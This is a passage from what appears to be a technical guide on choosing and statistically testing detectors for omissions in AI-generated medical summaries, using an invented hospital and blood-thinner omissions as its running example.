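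Qualification also ties the evidence to one version of the tool. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches software for errors, warns that each release that changes what the tool can do may need to be qualified again. It suggests freezing one version for certified work while research continues on another. A hospital whose detector runs on a supplier's hosted model should find out whether it can freeze the model's version too. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, earlier test results may not apply to the model in use.

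### Where the comparison fails

These methods assume that somebody has specified what the device should do. A pressure valve must open at a stated pressure, and everyone can agree afterwards whether it did. They could not always agree whether a detector had met the specification "flag any missing fact that the anaesthetist needs", because competent anaesthetists disagree about which facts those are. The hospital can get closer to a checkable specification by covering one item at a time, for example "raise a flag if the record lists a current blood thinner and the summary does not name it". The 1-in-300 target makes sense for that function but would mean very little for omissions in general.

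For hardware, the methods also assume known failure rates. Habli and colleagues observe that engineers typically specify the safety of a whole system as failure rates. Software does not wear out as hardware does. According to Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, developers show that software is fit for use mainly by appealing to standards, most of which identify the processes to follow at each integrity level. A detector built on a general-purpose language model has no catalogue of failure rates and usually lacks a development history that such a standard would accept.

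A detector's failures also follow a different pattern from a valve's. A valve that fails once in 300 demands may do so at unpredictable moments, whereas a detector may catch every omission of "warfarin" and miss every omission of "Eliquis", the brand name of a newer blood thinner. The detector's average miss rate then depends on how many patients take each drug. If local doctors switch their patients from warfarin to Eliquis, the miss rate rises even though the software hasn't changed.

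Comparing a detector to testing tools can also make it look less dangerous than it is. Pothon warns against treating tools like airborne software, because a tool's mistake reaches the aircraft only if it goes undetected at every later step in development. The hospital's detector runs again for each patient, sometimes hours before surgery, so it is closer to airborne software, and grading it as leniently as a checking tool would understate the evidence it needs.

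### Who checks the checker?

If the hospital needs a detector because it can't trust the summariser, it also needs a reason to trust the detector. Clegg and colleagues raise the same problem about LLM judges, asking "who judges the judge?" Adding a second model to assess the first doesn't solve this problem, because somebody then has to assess the second model.

In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), AI agents designed mechanical parts, and automatic checks decided whether each design was right. When the researchers re-ran and regraded all 519 stored attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. This exposed 17 silent failures that the original checks had hidden, more than a third of the 48 in the regraded set. Leaving aside one task with an ambiguous specification, a human expert working blind then overturned 4 of 62 verdicts, all from fail to pass. Because regrading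 and expert review found opposite kinds of error, using either alone would have given a misleading picture of the original checks.

Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that assurance can't provide an absolute guarantee, because the possible circumstances may be endless and resources are limited. He thinks it reasonable to spend effort in proportion to risk. The chain of checkers can stop at something people can examine without needing another model to judge it.

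One such stopping point is a simpler mechanism. When Clegg and colleagues asked their LLM judge how it scored coverage, it said it divided the number of the specialist's items that matched by their total number. The prompt the model had written for the task was vaguer, and nobody could confirm that the model was doing the division at all. If an ordinary program does the calculation, an engineer can trace it. But something else must still decide whether "SpO₂" and "arterial oxygen saturation" are the same item, so simple code can end the regress only for the parts of the job it can do alone.

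A smaller model may be no easier to examine. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* describes a detector that uses a lightweight language-processing model instead of the LLM it checks. The detector is cheaper to run and may not share the LLM's mistakes, but it still finds omissions by spotting statistical anomalies, so nobody can tell what it will miss by reading it line by line.

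Direct testing doesn't need another judge. A tester who deletes warfarin from a summary knows it is missing, so they can tell whether the detector caught the omission. This works only for omissions that somebody thought to seed, and proving a miss rate as low as 1 in 300 takes many of them.

Periodic human audit can find the rest. Suppose a nurse takes 1,000 unflagged summaries of patients on blood thinners each year and rereads the full records. At ten minutes each and £40 an hour, this would cost about £6,700. If the detector's sensitivity is only 90%, she should find about five omitted blood thinners. If it meets the 99.67% target, she will probably find none, because she would expect to find only about one every six years. Finding none in one year wouldn't prove that the detector meets the target, but finding five would be strong evidence that it doesn't. Even if she overlooked one omission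 in five, she would still find about four of the five, enough for the hospital to stop relying on the detector.

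## Choose a method for detecting omissions

The invented hospital's detector has to flag at least 299 of every 300 omitted blood thinners without giving staff too many false alarms. Any detector has to work out what the summary should contain and check whether it does. Methods differ mainly in where the list of required facts comes from, and those that need the fewest resources don't have a list.

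### Word counts and embeddings

BLEU and ROUGE, two long-established scores for machine-written text, count the words that an output shares with a person's version of the same text. In its simplest form, ROUGE is the share of the person's words that also appear in the output. Suppose a clinician's summary has 300 words, and the tool's summary is identical except that it omits "bleomycin in 2011, three cycles". The tool scores about 98%, the same as if it had omitted five words about the patient's holiday.

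The hospital wouldn't have a clinician's version anyway, because the tool is meant to save someone from writing one. The hospital could compare the summary with the record instead, but a good summary leaves out most of the record, so it would learn very little from a low score.

Embedding scores are less sensitive to wording. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is close to 1 when the texts are about the same things. Two summaries of the same patient can therefore score close to 1 even if only one of them mentions bleomycin.

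Clegg and colleagues object that such scores don't measure meaning as people understand it, or missing information. They cite a question-answering system for nuclear medicine whose word-based scores did not correlate with radiologists' assessments. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested simple word matching on meeting summaries that lacked one known fact. The AUROC, here the chance that a summary without the fact gets a worse score than a summary with it, was 0.512 for exact matching and 0.609 for counting how many of the fact's words appeared in the summary. Guessing would give 0.5.

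### Anomaly detection

A score for a whole text hides a single missing word. EmbedKDECheck, the detector from *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, therefore scores each word of the source separately:

1. A small language-processing model gives every word in the record and the summary its own embedding.
2. A program estimates how densely the summary's words fill each region of meaning. The density at a point x is (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ), where x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the summary's words and K is a bell curve that peaks at zero.
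3. The program calculates this density at each word of the record. If the summary has nothing about infections, "infection" gets a low density and therefore a high omission score.
4. The highest score of any word becomes the score for the whole summary, and the program flags the summary if that score passes a threshold.

The team tested EmbedKDECheck on 674 synthetic French medical reports. GPT-4 wrote one summary from each full report and another after the team deleted about half of the report's sentences at random. EmbedKDECheck flagged 88% of the incomplete summaries, and 93% of its flags were correct. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.91, which is the harmonic mean of those two rates. A cosine comparison of embeddings scored 0.80, as did two GPT-4 judges. Flagging every summary would have scored 0.67. EmbedKDECheck needs no graphics card and can run inside the hospital, which matters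 where privacy rules forbid sending records to an outside company.

But a summary written from half a report omits a great deal, while the hospital is worried about a summary that omits one drug. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested their own English adaptation of EmbedKDECheck on summaries that lacked a single fact. It scored 0.501, which is no better than guessing, though an adaptation may do worse than the original.

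The 93% also depends on half of the test summaries being incomplete. The figures imply that EmbedKDECheck wrongly flagged about 6.6% of the complete ones. In the invented hospital, where 1,500 of 100,000 summaries omit a blood thinner, it would produce 1,320 correct flags and about 6,500 false ones at the same detection and false-flag rates, so only 17% of flags would be correct.

The method doesn't measure clinical importance, so an unusual word about a patient's hobby could score as highly as a drug's name. It would probably also fail to detect that one blood thinner was omitted if the summary named another, because the two names have similar embeddings.

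### Asking a model what is missing

An alternative is to give an LLM judge the record and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) provided early evidence that this method may be unreliable. It deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed software changes, then gave models both versions and asked for the missing lines. This should be easier than checking a summary, because nothing has been reworded and every missing line counts as an omission.

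The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model got above 40% on the software changes. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead of deleting lines, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem when the omission is a single drug. Extra reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% and added about 8,000 tokens per task.

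These results are out of date, since developers have replaced all the leading models. The benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has the 2025 scores at the top. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists a May 2026 entry in which an older model, working through a code-based pipeline, scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. These figures are second-hand but plausible, because ordinary code can compare two nearly identical texts line by line. Line-by-line comparison doesn't work on a summary that rewords everything.

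More recently, Fox and colleagues found that their judges did little better than chance at telling a note with an omission from the complete version of the same note. A hospital has no complete version for comparison, so they also measured how often each judge flagged a note on its own, using 293 notes with one omission each and 112 complete notes. Their best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

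Asking the same judge eight times made little difference, as did using GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Telling one judge explicitly to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms, but the false alarm rate was already 12.1%. The choice of model clearly matters. A judge from the Gemini family did better with an unchanged prompt, flagging at most 3.6% of the complete notes, but it still flagged only about 20% of the notes with omissions.

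### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the question. "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for, whereas "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" does. Their pipeline works like this:

1. A model reads only the transcript of the consultation and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 of them.
2. A second call removes facts that are duplicates or lack support, and grades the severity of the rest.
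3. For each remaining fact, a judge decides whether the note contains it.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact with a "critical" grade is absent.

It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. It flagged 39.7% of the omissions graded critical in the benchmark. Each flag includes the missing fact and a quote from the transcript, so a clinician can check it quickly.

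The team also found a cheaper version by accident. In one of its searches, GEPA had written a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them, but the judge had no room to reason and the prompt did badly. When the team reran the prompt with room to reason, the judge flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, 58.9% of those with critical omissions, and 6.2% of the complete notes. This version cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But the judge outputs only a score out of 10, so whoever investigates a flag has to reread everything.

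The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, the judge's success at ranking a flawed note below the complete version rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786.

Averaging the verdicts loses much of this information, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Complete notes had 95.3% of their facts on average and notes with omissions had 92.9%. At the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

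Zhang (2026), in *A Matched Holistic Rubric Rivals Self-Decomposing Atomic Judges for Benchmark-Style Reference-Support Classification*, cautions that judges that split an answer into claims may perform well partly because their prompts are usually longer and more detailed. When Zhang gave a judge of whole answers a similarly detailed prompt, it rivalled the one that split them. This result applies only indirectly to Fox and colleagues' method, which lists facts from the source instead of splitting the answer.

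A more serious worry is that the pipeline resembles the way Fox and colleagues built their benchmark, since both list facts from the transcript. They reply that a separate fact-listing method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, ranked the pairs about as well. A physician also agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it and the best ordinary judge disagreed. However, that physician was one of the authors, and nobody outside the team has yet reviewed the judges' verdicts.

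Fact-listing also consistently misses omissions when the deleted fact is restated elsewhere in the note. Clinical notes often state a fact twice, perhaps once under "history" and again under "plan". When the researchers deleted the main statement but left a full restatement, the pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four. In 55 of 61 such cases, the surviving statement was under a different heading. These omissions can matter even though the fact is still in the note. If a summary mentions apixaban, a blood thinner, only in a paragraph about an old heart problem, an anaesthetist who reads only the list of current medicines won't know about it. Checking each section separately might catch this, but the researchers haven't tested that.

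Results were very different on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital therefore has to set its own threshold on local summaries rather than take one from a publication.

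A fact-listing detector also needs a separate check for hallucinations. The pipeline scored worse on average than each of the eight ordinary judges at spotting added or altered statements, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any facts.

### Learning from clinicians' past summaries

An LLM that lists facts has to process the whole record, which takes a lot of compute when the record is long. The facts it lists may also differ from those that clinicians consider important. OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues' detector, learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used.

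The team trained a fairly small model on the labelled sentences from 5,000 hospital admissions. It predicts whether a clinician's summary would reflect a given sentence, using the wording, the position in the record, the type of note and the surrounding sentences. For a new patient, the model scores every sentence in the record and keeps the 100 highest. An LLM then checks whether the new summary covers each one, and OmitEHR presents any that are missing as possible omissions. Because the LLM never checks more than 100 sentences, its cost doesn't grow with the length of the record. Screening a summary took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents, about a sixth of the cost of having an LLM judge the importance of every sentence.

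In the blinded review of 25 admissions, at least one of the two clinicians confirmed 56.4% of OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidates per admission as real omissions, but both confirmed only 28.4%. For the pipeline of language models, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. Because both clinicians confirmed only about half of the OmitEHR candidates that either one did, it is hard to say how many false alarms OmitEHR raises.

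Lin and colleagues measured how many of OmitEHR's flags were right, but not how many omissions it missed. To measure that, clinicians would have had to read whole records, at about 580 sentences per admission. A hospital therefore can't compare OmitEHR's miss rate with a target of one in 300.

OmitEHR may miss many omissions, because it never checks a sentence outside the top 100. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences labeled as reflected in the clinician's summary. An average admission had about 220 such sentences, so much of the shortfall is unavoidable with a limit of 100. Many of these sentences probably repeat the same facts, so the share of facts that go unchecked may be smaller than the share of sentences.

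Rare items are a bigger problem. The training summaries describe what happened during a hospital stay, so a clinician writing about pneumonia has little reason to mention chemotherapy from fifteen years ago. The invented hospital could train the model on its own anaesthetists' assessments instead. But bleomycin appears in only 1 record in 1,000, so a training set of 5,000 would include about five patients who had received it.

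The model can also learn clinicians' mistakes. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found that every one had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. In the larger collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. If anaesthetists have tended to overlook a particular risk, a detector trained on their summaries would probably miss it too.

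### Fixed rules for named items

The hospital's hazard log already lists the critical facts, and the text search for "bleomycin" checks for one of them. An ordinary program can run a similar check for each of the others. These checks are predictable and take little compute, and each flag shows which fact is missing.

A rule-based check works best when the record stores the item in a fixed form. A program can read a potassium result of 6.2 from a laboratory field and apply the gate that delays the operation at 6.0 or above. Free text is harder to check. Suppose a record says "warfarin stopped in 2019, now on apixaban" and the summary says "previously took warfarin". A rule that looks for any blood thinner in the summary will find warfarin and raise no alert, although the summary omits apixaban, the current drug. The rule has to check each drug and whether the patient still takes it.

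Synonyms and letters cause the same problems here as before. The bleomycin rule has to include the term "BEP", and the blood thinner rule has to cover the 600 patients a year whose drug isn't on the prescription list.

An LLM can help handle differences in wording if the questions stay narrow. For each item in the log, the hospital could ask a model whether the record shows that the patient currently takes a blood thinner, which one, and whether the summary names it. This keeps the separate verdicts that worked well for Fox and colleagues but replaces the model's list with one that clinicians wrote. It should also reduce false alarms about unimportant facts. The experiments support this combination only indirectly, because they used lists written by models.

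Rules that check for named items can't detect the omission of an item nobody named. They also can't replace RAGuard and similar systems, which try to prevent omissions by supplying the model with the right documents.

### Changing the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, a method by Karkehabadi and colleagues, changes one fact in the source and measures whether a language model then gives the summary a lower probability. Suppose a record says that a patient takes apixaban, and a program changes this to warfarin but leaves the summary as it was. If the summary mentions apixaban, it no longer fits the record, so its probability should fall. If the summary doesn't mention the drug, its probability should change little.

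To measure this, a language model calculates the probability of each token of the summary, given the source and the tokens before it. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

**ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)**

Here X is the source, and s₁ to s_T are the tokens of the summary S. The effect of changing the source from X to X′ is:

**Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)**

In an invented example, the score of a summary that names apixaban might fall from −1.20 to −1.35, so Δ is 0.15. The score of a summary that omits the drug might fall from −1.22 to −1.23, so Δ is 0.01. A small Δ suggests an omission. The method averages Δ over up to three different replacements, so the result depends less on any one of them.

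The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained a chosen fact. With four open models, the method's AUROC was 0.764 to 0.825. The best of the other methods tested, a small model that judged whether the summary implied the fact, scored 0.640. When the team matched summaries with changes to the wrong facts, the main method's AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so it responds to the particular fact.

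Unfortunately, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also altered the likelihood of the summary. With one replacement per fact, the AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779, but it fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 once the team subtracted the effect of rewording. If a patient record used a drug's generic name and the summary used its brand name, the summary might look as if it had omitted the drug.

COVERAGE-TRACE also requires somebody to choose the fact in advance. A hospital that knows which fact to look for can ask a strong model whether the summary contains it. Karkehabadi and colleagues compared their method mostly with small models, so it is unclear whether COVERAGE-TRACE would beat that simpler check. They also limited each source to 3,500 characters, far less than most patient records. For now, the method is interesting research but a poor choice for a hospital's main detector.

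### The York scoring scheme

Clegg and colleagues' demonstration takes its list of facts from another AI's work. One AI agent plays the anaesthetist and writes a brief on the patient's risks. Other agents play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own briefs. An LLM judge then scores, on five measures, how well the anaesthetist's brief matches each specialist's. Clegg and colleagues chose this scheme as a typical example, and they are critical of it.

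Coverage is the share of the risks listed by the specialist that the anaesthetist's brief also contains. The score for critical items depends on the quality gates, and missing one major gate caps that score at 0.4. The other measures are whether the statements are correct and specific, whether the most serious risks come first, and whether the recommended actions agree.

Suppose the anaesthetist's brief contains nine of the specialist's ten risks, but the tenth is a major gate. Everything else is perfect:

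| Measure | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 0.9 | 27 |
| Critical items | 30% | 0.4 | 12 |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | 1.0 | 20 |
| Prioritisation | 10% | 1.0 | 10 |
| Actionability | 10% | 1.0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **79** |

The scheme grades a total of 70 to 89 as "medium", so a brief with a potentially fatal omission would look fairly good. A separate rule therefore caps the total at 69 whenever the brief misses a major gate, which lowers the grade to "low" and sends the case to a person. Without this rule, even a brief with several major misses could be graded "medium". Those misses cap the score for critical items at 0.2, but the total would still be 73 if coverage stayed at 0.9.

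The cap only helps with items that have a gate. If the missing risk is bleomycin and nobody has written a gate for it, the critical items score stays at 1.0, the total is 97, and the grade is "high".

If both briefs omit bleomycin, the total can still be 100, because coverage measures agreement between the two briefs and a fact missing from both doesn't affect it. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that an error both agents make would go undetected. The specialist's brief is also a summary of the record and has its own omissions.

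A hospital that wants to use the scheme should keep the gates and drop the weighted total from its safety case. Good scores for style and ordering can't make up for omitting a blood thinner, just as including 37 facts doesn't make up for omitting one. Each gate should pass or fail on its own, and the program should check it against the full record.

### Is rereading the record still the only way?

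Automatic methods for finding omissions already existed in December 2025, so Clegg and colleagues' view that only a comparison by hand can find them was too strong even then, if taken literally. Fox and colleagues trace fact-listing for medical summaries back to MED-OMIT, a 2023 detector, and the paper on EmbedKDECheck appeared in November 2025. But the later experiments mostly support the view if it means that no automatic method can find omissions of every kind well enough for a safety case to rely on it.

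Suppose the invented hospital used the single fact-listing prompt, and it caught 58.9% of omitted blood thinners, the same share as for critical omissions in the benchmark. It would miss about 616 of the 1,500 omissions a year, and 12 patients would be harmed, while the hospital's limit is 0.1. It would also raise about 6,100 false alarms. At 5 cents a summary, the model would cost around $5,000 a year. If a nurse paid £40 an hour spent ten minutes on each false alarm, investigating them would cost about £41,000.

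Rereading by hand isn't guaranteed to catch every omission either. Fox and colleagues collected published figures for the share of errors that human reviewers catch, which ranges from about 25% to 92% depending on the task and whether the reviewer had the source. Even at 92%, a reviewer would miss 120 of the 1,500 omitted blood thinners, leading to 2.4 harms a year. A reviewer can also get tired or skip a letter when rereading a long record.

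The hospital has the best chance of meeting its target for blood thinners if it uses a separate detector for them instead of one detector for everything. That detector would apply a rule to the prescription list and ask an LLM narrow questions about the letters, which is much easier than having a judge look for any possible omission. It might catch 299 in 300 omissions, though only local testing can show whether it does. A judge that lists facts is worth adding as an extra check for facts that nobody can name in advance, but the safety case shouldn't depend on it.

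Combining methods can help when they miss different omissions, but their false alarms also add up. Fox and colleagues' pipeline and single prompt together flagged at least one flawed note from 84 of 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the single prompt alone.

The table below is the author's judgement based on these results. Nobody has tested all the methods on the same patient records.

| Kind of critical item | Example | Method to try first | What it is likely to miss |
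|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in a fixed field | Potassium result, drug on the prescription list | Fixed rule | Items recorded only in letters |
| Named item in free text | Bleomycin, BEP or ABVD | Fixed rule with synonyms, then narrow questions to an LLM | Unlisted wordings and unreadable scans |
| Item that needs a detail | Coronary stent with type and date | A separate question for each detail | Details that the record gives in several conflicting versions |
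| Statement that something is absent | No known drug allergies | Rule that the summary must have an allergy line, checked against the record | A wrong entry in the record |
| Item in the wrong part of the summary | Apixaban missing from current medicines but mentioned under history | Fixed rule applied to each section | Sections without clear headings |
| Common kind of fact in a very long record | Recent complication during a hospital stay | Model that learned from clinicians' summaries | Rare facts, and facts that clinicians tend to leave out |
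| Whole document lost | Letter that never reached the summariser | Program that compares the list of documents in the record with the list the model received | Documents missing from the record itself |
| Fact that nobody can name in advance | Typed account of a difficult breathing tube | Person rereading the record, with a fact-listing judge as an extra check | Possibly many, since neither comes close to 299 in 300 |

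## Test the detector

The invented hospital has picked a detector for blood thinners that applies a rule to the prescription list and asks a language model narrow questions about the letters. The safety case needs evidence that this detector misses no more than 1 omission in 300. Published scores can't supply it, because they come from other detectors, documents and omissions. The hospital has to run its own test:

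1. Define what counts as an omission and what counts as catching one.
2. Have experts establish what each summary in the test really lacks.
3. Collect enough omissions, both seeded and natural.
4. Run the detector as staff will use it, and count the misses for each type of item.
5. Once the tool is in use, check some of the summaries that the detector did not flag.

A flag should count as a catch only if it names the missing item. Suppose a summary omits both apixaban and a kidney result, and the detector flags only the kidney result. A tester who scored whole summaries would record a success, but the anaesthetist still wouldn't know about the apixaban. When Fox and colleagues ran their fact-listing pipeline on 87 real notes with a confirmed omission, it flagged 45 of them. Only 34 of those flags named the confirmed omission, according to a rough text match. Scoring by fact lowers the detection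 rate from 52% to 39%.

### Build the reference standard

The reference standard is the best available record of what each summary omits. To build it, two anaesthetists or pharmacists each read a patient's full record and list the current blood thinners before they open the summary. Then each checks the summary against that list. They work separately and don't see the detector's result, because it could sway them. In one check by Fox and colleagues, a physician graded ten facts that the pipeline had labelled critical. The physician agreed on one when grading blind and on six after a second look without blinding. About half of the change came from context the physician had not weighed in the quick first pass, but knowing the pipeline's answer may also have had an effect.

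The team should then measure how well the two readers agree. A plain percentage is misleading when omissions are rare. Suppose each reader finds an omission in 50 of 1,000 summaries, but they have only 30 of these summaries in common. They agree on 96% of all the summaries, because both find nothing missing in 930, but they agree on fewer than half of the 70 that either one marked. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

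**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Two readers who each marked 5% of summaries at random would agree on 90.5% of them (0.05² + 0.95²). Agreement of 96% therefore gives a κ of (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Poor agreement often means the definition is vague. In Fox and colleagues' work, two models graded the importance of clinical details without written criteria and reached a κ of only 0.18. Another pair reached 0.66 with a written rubric, but they graded a different set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap. A rubric for blood thinners has to specify whether aspirin counts and whether a drug the patient paused last week is "current".

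A third expert settles the disputes, and should also review some cases where the first two agreed. In a study by Lin and colleagues, two clinicians checked a model's labels and agreed with each other but not with the model on 58 sentences. A third annotator, working blind, agreed with the model's labels on 26 of them. The hospital should keep unresolved cases in the test and report the detector's sensitivity with and without them, because dropping them would leave only the easy cases.

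Even at the best published detection rate for human reviewers, 92%, each expert reader misses 8% of omissions. If two readers' mistakes are independent, both miss 0.64%, or 1 in 156. That is nearly twice the miss rate of 1 in 300 that the hospital wants to confirm, and the detector may well miss the same hard cases. The hospital therefore can't support its claim with expert reading alone and also needs omissions that it knows about for certain.

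### Existing summaries as an answer key

Summaries that anaesthetists have already written have omissions too, so they are an imperfect standard for scoring the detector, though using them would take less work. Fox and colleagues audited two collections of clinician-written notes against their transcripts and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies were critical.

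If the old summary lacks warfarin, the scoring counts a detector's correct flag as a false alarm and doesn't penalise a detector that misses the drug. A hospital that picked the detector with the best score could end up with the one most prone to miss what its anaesthetists miss.

Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcripts instead. One model listed the facts in each consultation and three others audited the list. The team tested this method on consultations it had scripted. Excluding 3 of 30 attempts that failed the audit, the models recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had written down. A hospital could use a model in the same way to catch facts its experts overlooked, provided the experts make their own lists first.

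### Seeded and natural omissions

A tester can produce hundreds of seeded omissions quickly by deleting known items from summaries that experts have confirmed are complete. Natural omissions are much more expensive to collect. At a 5% omission rate, the hospital would have to read about 18,000 records of patients on blood thinners to find the 898 omissions that the 1-in-300 target requires. At ten minutes per record and £40 an hour, this would cost about £120,000 per reader. For bleomycin, which the tool omits five times a year, collecting even 59 natural omissions would take 12 years.

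Deleting a fact properly is hard because a note may state it more than once. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. The team tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 attempts passed its checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who skips these checks will blame the detector for not flagging facts that are still in the summary. An awkward gap in the text could also reveal the omission.

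A clean deletion may not resemble the omissions a summariser makes by itself. Suppose a letter says "apixaban paused for dental work, restart Monday" and the summary says "apixaban paused". The summary names the drug but omits that the patient will be taking it again by the day of surgery. A tester who deletes whole drug names will never produce this kind of omission.

It isn't clear whether seeded faults are generally easier to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of computer hardware designs. On the same designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 seeded ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested AI agents on tracing faults in data pipelines, and the best model found the cause of 70% of the real faults but only 43% of the seeded ones. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both kinds, so a seeded test may be good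 enough for choosing between detectors even when its miss rates are wrong. But there were only ten real incidents, and nearly all were of a type that the seeded faults did not include.

Neither experiment involved omissions. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark of translation errors that includes them, compared natural translations with ones from a deliberately disturbed model. It warns that conclusions about detectors drawn from the disturbed translations probably won't hold for natural ones.

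The hospital can check whether its seeded omissions behave like natural ones. Reading 1,180 records of patients on blood thinners should turn up about 59 natural omissions and cost about £7,900 per reader. The team sorts these by form, such as a drug missing altogether, a drug with the wrong status, or a drug mentioned only under history. It then seeds omissions in the same forms and proportions. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a similar check, collecting 100 of a model's own arithmetic errors and measuring how many the paper's error generator had also produced. The generator covered nearly all of them, yet training on the injected errors failed to teach self-correction. Matching the forms is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that results on seeded omissions will hold for natural ones.

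A matched comparison tests this more directly. For each natural omission, the tester writes the fact back into the summary, deletes it with the usual seeding method, and runs the detector on both the original summary and the seeded one. Suppose the detector catches both omissions in 50 of the 59 pairs, only the seeded one in eight, and only the natural one in one. If natural and seeded omissions were equally hard to detect, a split this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The detector missed eight natural omissions but only one seeded omission, so its score on seeded omissions would overstate how well it catches natural ones.

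Even catching all 59 natural omissions would support a sensitivity of only 95%. At that sensitivity, the detector would miss 75 omissions a year, which would harm 1.5 patients, fifteen times the hospital's limit. The safety case therefore has to report the two results separately and state that the 1-in-300 claim depends on seeded omissions being as hard to find as natural ones.

### How many omissions the test needs

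If a detector's sensitivity is s, the chance that it catches all of n independent omissions is sⁿ. The hospital wants a test that a detector no better than s would pass at most 5% of the time, so it needs the smallest n for which sⁿ ≤ 0.05:

**n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln s**

For a sensitivity of 95%, this is 2.996 ÷ 0.0513, or 58.4, so the test needs 59 omissions. (This is the exact calculation behind the 3/n bound for records.) If the detector misses one omission, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one miss:

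**sⁿ + n(1 − s)sⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05**

| Sensitivity to show with 95% confidence | Omissions needed with no misses | Omissions needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.67% (1 miss in 300) | 898 | 1,422 |

One miss in 898 omissions therefore supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 190. At that rate, the hospital could have 0.16 harms a year. A hospital whose staff stop checking has a stricter target of 1 in 1,500, and showing that the detector meets it would take a test of 4,493 omissions with no misses.

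A good detector can fail these tests by chance. A detector that misses 1 in 3,000 omissions, a tenth of the target rate, still has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 898. If the hospital plans from the start to use 1,422 omissions and allow one miss, the same detector has an 8% chance of failing.

The hospital has to choose one plan before the test begins. Suppose it tests 898, sees one miss, and then adds 524 more, hoping to reach 1,422 with no further misses. A detector that misses exactly 1 in 300 would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance.

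The formulas assume independent omissions, so ten deletions from one patient's record count for little more than one. They also assume that nobody has used the test cases to improve the detector. When Fox and colleagues let a program rewrite their fact checker's prompt, the winning prompt scored 5.2 points better than the original on the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points worse on 47 that the program had not used. The hospital should therefore keep its test cases away from the supplier.

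### Results for each type of item

About 2% of the hospital's patients on blood thinners have the drug recorded only in a letter. If the 898 test omissions match the hospital's patients, about 18 will be of this type. A detector that misses all of these but catches everything else has a sensitivity of 98%, but it would miss 30 omissions a year, all in the same group of patients, and lead to 0.6 harms. A smaller test might not reveal the problem. With 59 omissions, there is a 30% chance that none involves a drug recorded only in a letter, in which case the detector would get a perfect score.

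The hospital should therefore report results separately for each drug, each place in the record and each form of omission. Fox and colleagues' single fact-listing prompt flagged 37% of notes on average, but the rate depended on how much of the deleted fact survived elsewhere in the note. It flagged 53% of notes where nothing survived, 28% where a fragment did, and 7% where a full restatement did.

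Each group also needs enough cases. Catching all 18 letter-only omissions would show only that the detector catches at least 85% of that type. Letter-only omissions make up 2% of all omissions, so missing 15% of them would use up nearly all of the hospital's allowance of 1 in 300. The tester can seed extra letter-only omissions, perhaps 299, and then weight each type's result by its share of real omissions when calculating the average.

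### Misses that nobody counts

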